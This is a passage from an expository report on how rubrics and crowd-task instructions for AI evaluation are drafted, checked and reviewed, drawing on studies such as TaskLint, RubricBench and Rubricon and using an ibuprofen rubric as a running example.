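*TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) presents a tool that checks crowd-work instructions much as a linter scans code for likely mistakes before anyone runs it. The author writes a draft with placeholders, such as a course subject, and uploads a table of values to fill them. TaskLint then lists phrases that might confuse a worker, and the author fixes or ignores each one. For example, it flags the subject "HCI" because it could mean human-computer interaction or host controller interface. It also flags missing units, vague quantities such as "a lot", and questions with no instruction for cases that have no answer.

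TaskLint detects 19 of the 25 kinds of ambiguity on its designers' list. It can't detect missing or incorrect steps, because that would require knowledge of the subject. A similar checker for rubrics might flag the word "short" in the ibuprofen example, but it wouldn't detect that the rubric omits kidney disease.

In a test of TaskLint, 20 people who had never designed crowd tasks each wrote instructions for three tasks. The researchers showed them the answers that workers should produce, but no instructions, so that they couldn't copy the researchers' wording. The participants then revised their drafts with TaskLint, which produced 330 warnings, or 5.5 per task. They found fewer than half of the warnings useful.

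| Warning | Times shown | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction for cases without an answer | 76 | 54% |
| Name could be a person, place or organisation | 44 | 39% |
| More than one person may have this name | 41 | 27% |
| No units given for the answer | 15 | 80% |
| Steps may contradict each other | 14 | 7% |
| All warnings, including kinds not listed | 330 | 47% |

Contradiction warnings did worst, which is unfortunate because repeated patching tends to create contradictions. Current language models would probably find them more reliably than the 2019 model TaskLint used.

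Next, 439 workers on Mechanical Turk carried out either the original or the revised tasks. The odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high with the revised instructions, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 61%. Workers also finished about 6% faster. However, no group revised its drafts without the warnings, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. Using TaskLint also took task authors some time, but Manam and colleagues don't report how much.

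For *What Is Unclear?* (Nouri, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers rated 1,332 real task descriptions from Mechanical Turk for overall clarity and seven specific flaws. In 52% of the descriptions, the requester had at least partly failed to explain what would make an answer acceptable, and in 50% the steps were incomplete. Difficult wording affected only 32%. If guideline authors are like these requesters, they need more help with missing information than with difficult wording.

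The researchers then trained classifiers to spot each flaw from the text alone. For most flaws, the better classifiers were right 61 to 74% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50 to 68% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

*Supporting Requesters in Writing Clear Crowdsourcing Task Descriptions Through Computational Flaw Assessment* (Nouri, Prakash and colleagues, 2023) presents ClarifyIt, a program that uses the same ratings to advise people who write task descriptions. The writer enters a title and a description, and the program scores the text from 0 to 100 for overall clarity and for each of seven specific qualities. Each score comes with a definition, a good example and a bad one. The writer can revise and rescore the text as often as they like.

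In a test with 122 people, most of them new to the job, the average score for overall clarity rose from 51 for the first version of a description to 65 for the best-scored version. The researchers picked the highest-scoring version, so this comparison was bound to favour it. Workers' votes are better evidence. Workers compared 100 pairs of descriptions without knowing which version came first, and 76% of their votes favoured the best-scored version for overall clarity and 60% for wording. Nobody tested whether workers did the tasks any better.

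Revising by score also has risks. In ClarifyIt, 24% of revisions lowered the scores, and 42 of the 122 authors finished with a version that scored lower than one of their earlier drafts. A vendor using such a tool would at least need to let authors restore an earlier draft.

The definitions may be as useful as the scores. Of the 57 people who wrote a first draft before opening the tool, 24 revised it after reading the definitions and before seeing any score. Their overall clarity scores rose by an average of eight points. But people who saw the definitions before they started did not write clearer first drafts. A checklist may therefore work better for revising a draft than for starting one, and it takes almost no effort to provide. Only about 20% of the participants thought they were likely to use ClarifyIt again, while 38% thought it unlikely, so most can't have felt that it saved them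 much trouble.

For rubrics, the nearest equivalent comes from Snorkel AI, a vendor. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model damage 60 rubrics written by human experts in known ways, for example by deleting criteria or making the wording subjective. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to name each rubric's fault or say it had none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. An author relying on it would have lost a lot of time to false alarms, though newer models may do better.

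A statistical classifier identified the fault in 75% of the damaged rubrics. But it worked by comparing each rubric with its undamaged original, which an author writing a first draft doesn't have.

### Asking workers to find the hard cases

Automatic checkers are weakest on cases that nobody has thought of. Crowd workers can look for these cases instead, as Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021) proposed in *In Search of Ambiguity*. Their method, called FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL, has three stages:

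1. Workers read the draft instructions, search the internet for examples that the instructions don't settle, and give each one a short tag.
2. The requester picks some of the examples and marks each as a yes or a no.
3. The software adds them to the instructions, and other workers label the data.

The researchers tried this with questions about pictures of dogs. One worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", which showed the researchers that the term also means a small breed. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

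Workers also needed clear instructions for finding ambiguity. In early trials, some sent in optical illusions and other pictures that were ambiguous in general. Of 15 examples from workers who couldn't see what others had found, 9 fitted the request and 4 were useful. When workers could see earlier finds, 14 of 15 fitted but only 5 were useful, so the requester has to look through about three examples to get one worth adding.

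For the labelling stage, the researchers gave each of three questions two possible meanings. The table shows how often workers' labels matched the intended meaning.

| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous pictures | Tags only | Pictures and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs | 75.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Dog: real dogs, wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
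| Fake dog: animals that look like dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 68.5% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, statues | 78.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% | 96.6% |

Averaged over the six tasks, workers' accuracy was 72% with no examples, 78% with random examples and 89% with tags. The gains were largest where the requester wanted something unexpected, while workers hardly needed help when "toy dog" had its everyday meaning.

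Tags did better than pictures on every task, probably because the tag "statue" covers every statue, while a photograph shows only one. Workers also applied the examples to similar cases. On the task that included wolves and foxes, accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% with random examples to 100% with ambiguous pictures, even though these included a robot dog and no stuffed toy. So an author may not need to list every awkward case if the listed ones make the principle clear.

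These gains are probably larger than a real project would see. The test used only 40 pictures, and the researchers deliberately included many hard ones, some of which came from the same search for ambiguous examples. They also acted as the requesters themselves and did not record how long their part took. Still, clicking on examples is less work than thinking them up, and crowd workers did the searching.

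Sprout, a tool by Bragg, Mausam and Weld, also uses workers to find problems but leaves the rewriting to the author. Workers first label a sample using the draft instructions, and the software picks out the items they disagreed on. Other workers then decide whether each item has more than one defensible answer. If it does, they write a rule to settle it, and if it doesn't, they write a test question for training future workers. The author sees the problems in groups, with the most confusing first, next to a text editor containing the instructions.

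Eleven students, most of whom had posted crowd tasks before, improved one set of instructions with Sprout and another with a tool that only let them sort the items themselves. Two experts who didn't know which tool the students had used for each set rated the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguous case they covered.

| Task | Expert | Sprout | Sorting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an image of a car? | First | 4.0 | 2.8 |
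| | Second | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Is this a website about travel? | Both | No difference | No difference |

With so few participants, even the differences on the car task could be due to chance (p = 0.11 for each expert). Most participants preferred Sprout, but about half said they would use both tools. One participant wanted to sort items alone first so that the workers' opinions wouldn't influence her idea of the task. That is a reasonable worry for specialist guidelines, where the author may know much more than the labellers.

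Bragg and colleagues describe Sprout as quicker for authors, but their experiment couldn't show this because everyone had the same 18 minutes per task. Sprout also moved work to the crowd. Three workers examined each of 300 items per task, at 5 cents an image and 7 cents a website, for a total of $45 for the cars and $63 for the travel sites. At the $8 an hour the researchers were aiming for, that is roughly six and eight hours of work.

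If an author earns $100 an hour, a requester who spends $45 on Sprout would save money if it saved the author more than 27 minutes. If a medical guideline needed nurses at $50 an hour because ordinary workers couldn't recognise the hard cases, the same six hours or so of work would cost about $280.

### Editors that test a draft on real answers

A rubric author can also look for hard cases by testing the draft on actual answers. If the ibuprofen rubric lacks its dosing penalty, the editor gives answers A and C the same score, and the author can see what is missing by reading C. The test works only if the sample includes an answer like C and somebody reads it.

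EvalGen, the tool in which Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift, works on this principle. Bai and colleagues built iRULER to suggest improvements to a user's rubric. The user can also apply a draft rubric to a piece of writing and click on a mark to see why the text got that level and not a higher one. If the explanation relies on something the user never meant, the rubric's wording needs work.

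In an experiment on writing rubrics, 36 people used either iRULER or a simpler alternative, such as written feedback from a language model. The iRULER group's rubrics improved most. But a language model both gave the advice and marked the results, so the improvement may partly show that people followed the advice. The experiment tested advice on the rubric itself, and only six volunteers in a separate study tried their rubrics on real writing. That study had no comparison group, so the benefit of trying out a rubric on real writing hasn't been measured.

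Testing rubrics adds to their authors' workload. In the Canvas Medical project, nearly half of the clinicians' rubrics failed a test of whether they could separate a good note from a bad one. Software did the grading, but the clinicians still had to read the notes and rewrite the rubrics that failed. A vendor that adds such a test without extending the deadline gives authors more work to do in the same time.

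### Training courses for authors

Training takes time once and might help with every later document. Mercor's *Rubric Academy Fellowship* is a self-guided course of three to five hours for experts in any field. Its three parts cover writing prompts, describing an ideal answer, and structuring criteria and scores. Mercor pays $50 to $150 to people who finish the course and an optional practice task, and they can then apply for its specialist projects. The stipend works out to $10 to $50 an hour, well below the average of $105 an hour that Mercor reports for its platform, so authors earn less while they train.

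Mercor gives no figures on whether graduates of its course write better rubrics, finish them faster or have fewer sent back. It stresses that the course offers background knowledge and does not tell contractors how to do their work. Workers' lawsuits over how closely Mercor controls its contractors may explain why it makes this distinction. But a new author probably learns more from specific rules, such as putting only one assertion in each criterion, than from a general overview.

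Teachers who write exam questions seem to learn to avoid common flaws, so a course may help rubric authors too. Mercor could test its own course cheaply by giving it to half of a new group of authors before their first project and to the other half afterwards. It could then compare how many rubrics reviewers return from each half.

### How a form shapes what people write

Authors usually enter a rubric into a form, and the form's fields can affect what they write. Most of the direct evidence comes from crowd workers. Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier project in which Alonso and colleagues required workers to comment on a task. Many typed something unhelpful just to fill the box, and the researchers made the comments optional.

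Sprout's designers found that small changes to a form could also improve the answers. The form's first version had one box for suggesting a rule and another for justifying a test question, and some workers wrote in the wrong one. The designers reduced these errors by first asking whether the item was ambiguous and then showing only the relevant box. Workers often wrote several sentences that missed the point when they had to explain an ambiguity freely, but when they had to add a rule to the instructions, they wrote short phrases such as "is a toy bird", which an author could use directly.

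The choice of scale also matters. In a pilot for their collection of task descriptions, Nouri and colleagues had workers judge flaws with either a yes/no answer or a five-point scale. Depending on the flaw, all the workers gave the same answer for 40 to 63% of descriptions with the yes/no form, and for 50 to 75% with the five-point scale after the researchers discarded unreliable workers. Yes/no fields are therefore not necessarily more consistent, even though they give workers fewer ways to disagree. The pilot covered only 48 descriptions, and discarding workers may account for some of the difference.

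Authors can also write to satisfy a score. One ClarifyIt user began with a single sentence asking for pieces of text on arbitrary topics. In the highest-scoring version, which is much longer, the user promises to pay workers who have "met the criteria" but gives only one criterion, a minimum word count. The user had added the heading that the tool checks for but very little of the content.

A checker can even score a rubric higher because of a fault. As Aich and colleagues merged more of a rubric's separate criteria, their measure of its relevance to its task rose. An author could therefore raise the score by combining "short" and "plain" into one criterion, even though this makes the rubric harder to apply.

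A required minimum number of criteria probably has the opposite effect. None of these studies tested it on rubric authors, but the scoring formula shows what could go wrong. Suppose the form requires six criteria and the ibuprofen author has only four. The author adds "is polite" and "answers the question in English", worth 3 points each. All three answers meet both.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
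|---|---|---|---|
| Score with four criteria | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score with two fillers added | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The gap between the safe answer A and the dangerous answer C has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.25, even though the line about dosing hasn't changed. Leaving the two boxes empty would have done less harm.

Yes/no fields may also strengthen a hurried author's preference for criteria that are easy to check. An author can enter "Mentions a pharmacist" as it is, but has to choose a cut-off before entering a criterion that calls for judgement.

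In iRULER, the weights must add up to 100. If a rubric has four criteria worth 25 each and the author adds a fifth criterion of equal weight, every criterion falls to 20. This discourages padding, but an author who discovers a new danger late has to take points from other criteria. The system also has no obvious place for deductions, so the author would probably turn the dosing penalty into a reward for not recommending a dose, which would raise answer C's score.

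## Rubrics drafted by models

A language model can check an author's wording or write the whole rubric. Writing one this way cost about two cents in the Canvas Medical study. Some projects have a person edit the model's draft before it goes to the grader, while others use it unedited.

### Editing a draft

*PPT-Eval*, the test of PowerPoint skills, gives an idea of how much work remains after models draft a rubric. Each of its 120 rubrics is a tree of checks. Short programs run the checks, confirming, for example, that an edit to one slide left the others unchanged. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted both the checks and the programs. Six experts each revised the drafts for two of the 12 presentations, then revised one another's rubrics. They also simulated half-finished work to see whether it received sensible partial credit.

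The 150 hours come to 75 minutes per rubric. To test the rubrics, the experts prepared two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, ranging from no progress to a perfect result. Scores from the rubrics ranked the attempts in much the same order as the experts intended, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77. The agreement was probably higher because the same group had revised the rubrics and prepared the attempts. During the test, the researchers found more faults in the rubrics, which had already been through two rounds of revision. They didn't time anyone writing a rubric from scratch, so the hours saved by the drafts are unknown.

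Software developers had a similar experience with model-drafted rubrics for judging bug fixes. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that they revised 44 of 50 drafts but never had to start one over. In ten drafts, they loosened criteria that matched one known fix too closely and could have failed a different but correct one. In nine, they removed false statements, such as a wrong explanation of the bug's cause.

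Schoolteachers also write rubrics, usually with several levels of performance for each criterion. Riahi, Patukale and colleagues ran summer workshops for 25 teachers (*AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces*, 2026). The teachers wrote a rubric by hand for a programming exercise, then generated one with a commercial tool, MagicSchool.ai, and rated the tool's version. Apparently only 16 teachers answered the rating questions, judging by the decimals in the averages.

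| Statement about the generated rubric | Average agreement (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The levels of performance are clearly different | 4.13 |
| It fits the goals of the assignment | 4.00 |
| It covers what I wanted to grade | 3.81 |
| The language suits the students' age | 3.50 |
| I could easily adapt it to my classroom | 3.50 |
| I could add, remove or revise criteria without difficulty | 2.75 |

Many of the teachers rarely wrote rubrics from scratch because it took too long, and they welcomed a starting draft. But they found the wording generic and the priorities sometimes wrong. The tool once treated an optional feature of the exercise as a main criterion. The low score for editing matters because people may leave a faulty criterion in place if it is a nuisance to change.

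Some teachers thought the tool worked best for experienced colleagues, since novices might copy and paste whatever it produced. Others thought teachers who knew little about the subject would benefit most. Both could be right, because the people who save the most effort may also be the least able to spot the tool's mistakes. Riahi and colleagues measured opinions and did not time the teachers or test the edited rubrics.

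### Whether editors notice what is missing

An editor may stay too close to a draft, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving rubric authors drafts with known omissions, so the evidence comes from other kinds of writing.

The closest experiment involved audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, had 30 novices write descriptions from scratch, edit drafts from a simple prompt, and edit drafts from a model that had received professional guidelines. The better drafts saved the novices time and effort, while they deleted and rewrote more of the poorer ones. Editors added missing information in every condition, but the existing wording influenced their changes, and they didn't always correct subtle mistakes. They could also compare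 the draft with the video, whereas a rubric author has no such record of everything a good answer should contain.

Expertise may reduce anchoring. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On average, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the model's abstracts, but people with doctorates edited those abstracts substantially more. Frequent use of AI made no clear difference. The model's abstracts may have needed less work, so the smaller edits weren't necessarily worse.

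*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, argues that reviewers cannot reliably find omissions even in principle. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but can find a relevant case that the model left out only by redoing the research, because nothing in the text points to it. If that is right, an editor could agree with every line of an ibuprofen rubric and approve it without noticing that the dosing penalty is missing.

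*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of either.

Whether a reviewer notices an omission may depend on where the clue to it is. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses an automated checker to compare 132 drafts that clinicians had used with 1,438 they had discarded. The used drafts had fewer errors overall (0.27 per draft, compared with 0.69), and incomplete answers to the patient's question were 8 percentage points less common among them. A clinician can spot that kind of omission by rereading the question.

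Failure to tell the patient to seek more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points *more* common in the used drafts. That is only one or two messages out of 132 and could easily be chance, but the pattern is plausible. In the ibuprofen example, an editor would probably notice a rubric that ignored the blood-pressure tablets, because the user mentions them, but would have to think of kidney disease unprompted.

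The physicians' results suggest a rough test of when editing a draft leaves fewer gaps than writing from scratch. If editors restore a third of the missing criteria, two-thirds stay missing, so the edited rubric will be more complete only if the draft omitted less than 1.5 times as many criteria as the author would have omitted alone. If editors restore only a quarter, the limit falls to 1.33 times. Rubric editors may do better or worse than physicians reading messages. A draft that fails this test might still be worth using if it saves enough time.

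### When no person writes the rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of model-written and human-written rubrics. It consists of 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The researchers selected difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was more neatly formatted or at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists.

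A judge model then chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human-written rubric. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
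| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judge was the same within each row, so the difference of 22 to 28 percentage points between the last two columns comes from the rubrics. On the safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. There were only about 80 of these questions, but 25.3% is far worse than guessing. The model's rubrics usually lacked criteria for when to refuse, so they could favour an answer that complied when it should have refused.

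Two examples show how a rubric can reverse a judgement. One user asked for Java code to convert every database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so and to define a smaller set of queries it could handle. The model-written rubric required particular programming tools instead, and the judge preferred code falsely presented as covering every query. Another user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Recommending an ibuprofen dose without asking about kidney disease is the same kind of mistake.

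Having the models write more rubrics, or revise them repeatedly, barely helped. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric. Most of those rubrics had only four to six criteria, so two were a substantial part of each. Still, the result suggests that a few well-chosen human criteria can be more useful than a long list from a model.

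These results probably overstate the difference on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose pairs that would mislead a careless judge. Three people also worked on each human rubric, which is more care than a hurried vendor author can take. And models have improved since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. But model-written rubrics can also do harm on other tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites an experiment in which simple ones reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

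Model-drafted rubrics fare better when people rate them directly. In *ADARUBRIC*, Ding (2026) asked five experts to rate rubrics for 60 tasks that AI agents perform on websites, with software tools and in code. Each generated rubric described about five broad qualities, such as error recovery.

| Source of the rubric | Relevance (1 to 5) | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same general rubric for every task | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
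| Manual template for the field | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Model, for the task | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Experts | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The model came close to the experts and did better than the manual templates. It sometimes missed unusual cases, such as how an agent should handle a limit on how often it may send requests, or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a website uses to keep out automated visitors. Experts who have run such agents know that these can stop a task entirely. The ratings may also be generous, since a person rating completeness has to notice what is missing.

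The newest of these methods tries to find omissions by testing the rubric on answers. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the vendor Handshake AI, describes a system that drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The system then looks for gaps, partly by writing deliberately bad answers that might still score well and turning their defects into new criteria. Finally, it removes criteria that seem misleading.

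To evaluate the system, the researchers ranked eight models' answers with its rubrics and with experts' rubrics. The average correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.36 for a single draft to 0.43 after two rounds of refinement. Testing the rubric on bad answers gave the largest gain in the first round, and borrowing extra criteria from the unused drafts didn't help.

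However, the last step could remove an important criterion. The system deletes any criterion that the strong model's answers pass less often than the weak model's by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose one criterion is that an answer about ibuprofen should not recommend a dose, and the strong model recommends one more often because its answers are fuller. If two of its five answers pass, compared with two of the weak model's three, the pass rates are 40% and 67%, and the system deletes the criterion. This rule relies on the stronger model's answers being better, which is usually a reasonable assumption but is wrong for mistakes that more capable models make more often.

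### Why a close match to a human rubric can mislead

Most of these comparisons treat the human rubric as correct. In *RubricBench*, automatic methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may have been sensible additions. In a smaller sample, they rated 17.9% of the models' criteria as unnecessary, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. Most unmatched criteria may therefore be relevant to the request, even if they aren't the most important.

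In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) compared rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with those written by the HealthBench physicians. On 300 conversations, 56% of the criteria in each set had no close match in the other. Showing the model rubrics that physicians had written for 20 similar questions reduced this share to about 41% for both sets, but also made the model repeat itself more.

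One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians wrote 14 criteria, including deductions for telling her to perform manoeuvres that a person giving birth can't do on herself. The model's 10 criteria covered urgent transfer and warning signs but missed most of the practical detail.

The model also made a more basic mistake, which a careful editor could spot by reading the rubric. Five of its criteria describe good behaviour, such as avoiding "definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment", but carry negative points. A grader that took them literally would deduct 17 points from a perfect answer, cancelling the 17 points it had earned. Mistakes like this may explain why the model's rubrics gave an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

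The physicians' rubric has a problem too, because it appears to contradict itself. It gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A model that copied both lines would match the physicians better but would also reproduce the apparent contradiction.

Tkachenko and colleagues found other faults in expert work. They excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks because the criteria were sometimes vague and required inconsistent levels of numerical precision. They also found that physicians' answers in HealthBench did not score highly on the physicians' rubrics.

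Even when the human rubrics are good, similar wording doesn't guarantee similar grading. Dhole and Agichtein trained a version of their model partly to write rubrics that resembled the physicians'. Its similarity score rose from 0.521 to 0.551, but the correlation between grades from its rubrics and grades from the physicians' rubrics fell from 0.426 to 0.331. Comparing grades is therefore more useful than comparing text. But two experts' rubrics can also rank answers differently, as the Canvas Medical clinicians' often did. Without knowing how closely two experts' grades correlate, it is hard to say how far Rubricon's 0.43 falls short of expert agreement.

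### Secret use of chatbots

Labs hire people partly because models' judgement isn't good enough, so vendors usually forbid contractors from using chatbots. A worker with too little time has a reason to break the rule, as the retail expert in Dzieza's feature did.

Vendors do dismiss people for using AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media on September 22, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but neither OpenAI nor its vendors gave a number. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

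Most of what is known about this work concerns labellers. Eight days earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) had described contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarised what the user wanted, then rated and criticised possible answers according to instruction guides. Neither report shows that any of the people dismissed wrote rubrics. The contractor who shared a termination letter with Cox spoke of needing "a little boost" in work that brought no joy, and didn't blame a deadline either.

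The rules for catching authors who use chatbots are strict but imprecise. One document told reviewers not to use AI detectors, which it called unreliable, or even Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. Reviewers were to judge the overall pattern and not tell contractors what had made them suspicious. Signs of AI use included repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Using speed as a sign is a problem because the industry also removes people for being slow. An honest author who reuses stock criteria to meet a target could look much like one who pasted criteria from a chatbot.

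If rubric authors use chatbots secretly, the lab may pay expert rates for criteria it could have generated for cents, without knowing that those criteria need a different kind of check. Different authors' rubrics could also share more of the same faults. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites research in which one model's rubrics were consistent with each other but differed considerably from those of other models. If 50 authors all consult the same chatbot, their rubrics may all omit kidney disease, and a manager could mistake their close agreement for quality.

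### A shorter job or a hidden one

The best argument for model-written drafts is that much of a rubric is predictable. A model can quickly list a prompt's explicit requirements in the right format, leaving the expert more time for difficult criteria. The developers and teachers found drafts useful even though they had to correct them, and a small model did better on the physicians' criteria after training on Rubricon's unedited rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts always review the results. They say that reviewing a draft saves an enormous amount of time compared with starting from nothing, though they didn't measure how much.

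Drafts may also make the remaining work easier to overlook. An unedited rubric looks finished, so a vendor may set a time target based on how long it takes to read one. The *PPT-Eval* experts had 75 minutes per rubric for two rounds of revision and some trial answers. An author with 15 minutes could correct the negative points in the childbirth rubric but would have little time to consider what else could go wrong during labour.

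On balance, the evidence supports using models to draft the predictable criteria more than it supports shortening the author's deadline by the time this saves. Models have done worst on refusals, missing information and unusual cases, where omitting a criterion can make training reward the wrong answer. An author could write three or four criteria for these cases before reading the model's draft. This would reduce the risk of anchoring, and the results with two human criteria suggest that even a short list could help.

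Vendors would also have to allow chatbots openly and record who wrote each line. Reviewers could then focus on the lines that no expert had written. The vendor could also find out how often experts change a draft and how long that takes them. It can't learn either under the present bans, because an author who uses a chatbot has good reason to hide it.

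## How specifications are checked before use

Review is the last chance to catch a hurried author's mistakes before labellers or a grader apply a specification. Projects that describe their reviews mostly combine four checks: a second author reads the draft, several people use it to grade the same answers, someone tries it on answers of known quality, and someone tries to earn points with a bad answer. Nobody seems to have compared all four on the same set of faults, so the pairings of checks and faults below are inferred from the ibuprofen example.

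| Fault in the rubric | Check most likely to find it | Check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| No line on dosing advice | Trying to earn points with a bad answer | Measuring agreement |
| "Short and plain", with no limit | Measuring agreement | Reading by a second author who assumes the same limit |
| Rewards for both brevity and a full list of tablets | Reading by a second author | Trying answers that involve only one tablet |
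| A line calling the combination safe for everyone | Reading by a second expert | Measuring agreement |
| A penalty of −1 instead of −4 | Trying answers of known quality | Measuring agreement |

### A second author's reading

For *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of expert-level tasks, at least one other expert in the field reviewed each rubric and sent it back for revision until all issues were resolved. Most rubrics had 15 to 40 criteria. This process can fix only the issues a reviewer notices, and reviewers may miss omissions.

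A second expert similarly reviewed the legal and financial rubrics of Akyürek and colleagues, editing each draft and sending comments to its author. At the end of the project, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the researchers report 93.9% agreement that the criteria were valid. But a rubric that left out an important criterion could still score 100% on this test, because the expert judged only the criteria it contained.

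A second author is more likely to find an omission by writing a separate list before seeing the first. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and pairs differed by 3.6 on average. That appears to be a difference in length, so the difference in content may have been larger. Yet the annotators rated all the model-written rubrics for these questions acceptable or mainly acceptable, so approving a rubric is evidently a much easier test than reproducing it.

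How a project merges the lists also matters. Zhang and colleagues say that only "consensus-based criteria" survived when the senior reviewer for *RubricBench* merged them. If that means dropping every line that only one annotator wrote, it could remove the most valuable ones. Suppose two authors read different samples of five answers, and a mistake appears in one in ten answers. Each author has a 41% chance of seeing it. The chance that at least one of them sees it is 65%, but the chance that both do is only 17%. Keeping every sensible line would therefore make the rubric more complete than one author's work, while keeping only the shared lines would make it less complete.

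### Measuring agreement

A project can find vague wording by asking two people to grade the same answers separately. *FinProBench* (2026), a test of financial AI agents, has two people or two models score the same piece of work, then revises or removes criteria they often disagree on.

Reviewers can agree on a high percentage of verdicts even when a criterion is vague. Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 answers about ibuprofen is "short and plain".

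| | Second reviewer: met | Second reviewer: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: met | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First reviewer: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. But each of them passes 80% of the answers, so if they had given those verdicts at random, they would both pass an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

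kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each reviewer had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% would give a kappa of 0.6.

The correction for chance agreement can be larger in real studies. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), a study of software requirements, five specialists judged whether 18 reported problems were genuine. Pairs of specialists agreed 61.1% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.13. In a separate test, an automated judge and an expert agreed on 87.5% of 120 verdicts in the first round and 92.5% in the last, while kappa fell from 0.75 to 0.70. These figures imply that chance agreement rose from 50% to 75%, which happens when one verdict becomes much more common than the other.

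Even perfect agreement between graders, a kappa of 1, can't show that a rubric is right. If a rubric gives credit for saying that ibuprofen is safe for everyone, two graders who follow it will agree with each other and both reward a dangerous answer. They will also agree about every line in a rubric that omits kidney disease, and their agreement won't reveal the omission.

Removing the criteria that graders agree on least can make a rubric worse. When pairs of instructors graded the student proposals in *Exposía*, they agreed least on the criteria about content, such as the motivation and methodology of the research. Deleting those criteria would make the grades more consistent, but the rubric would no longer assess the substance of the proposals.

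### HealthBench's physicians

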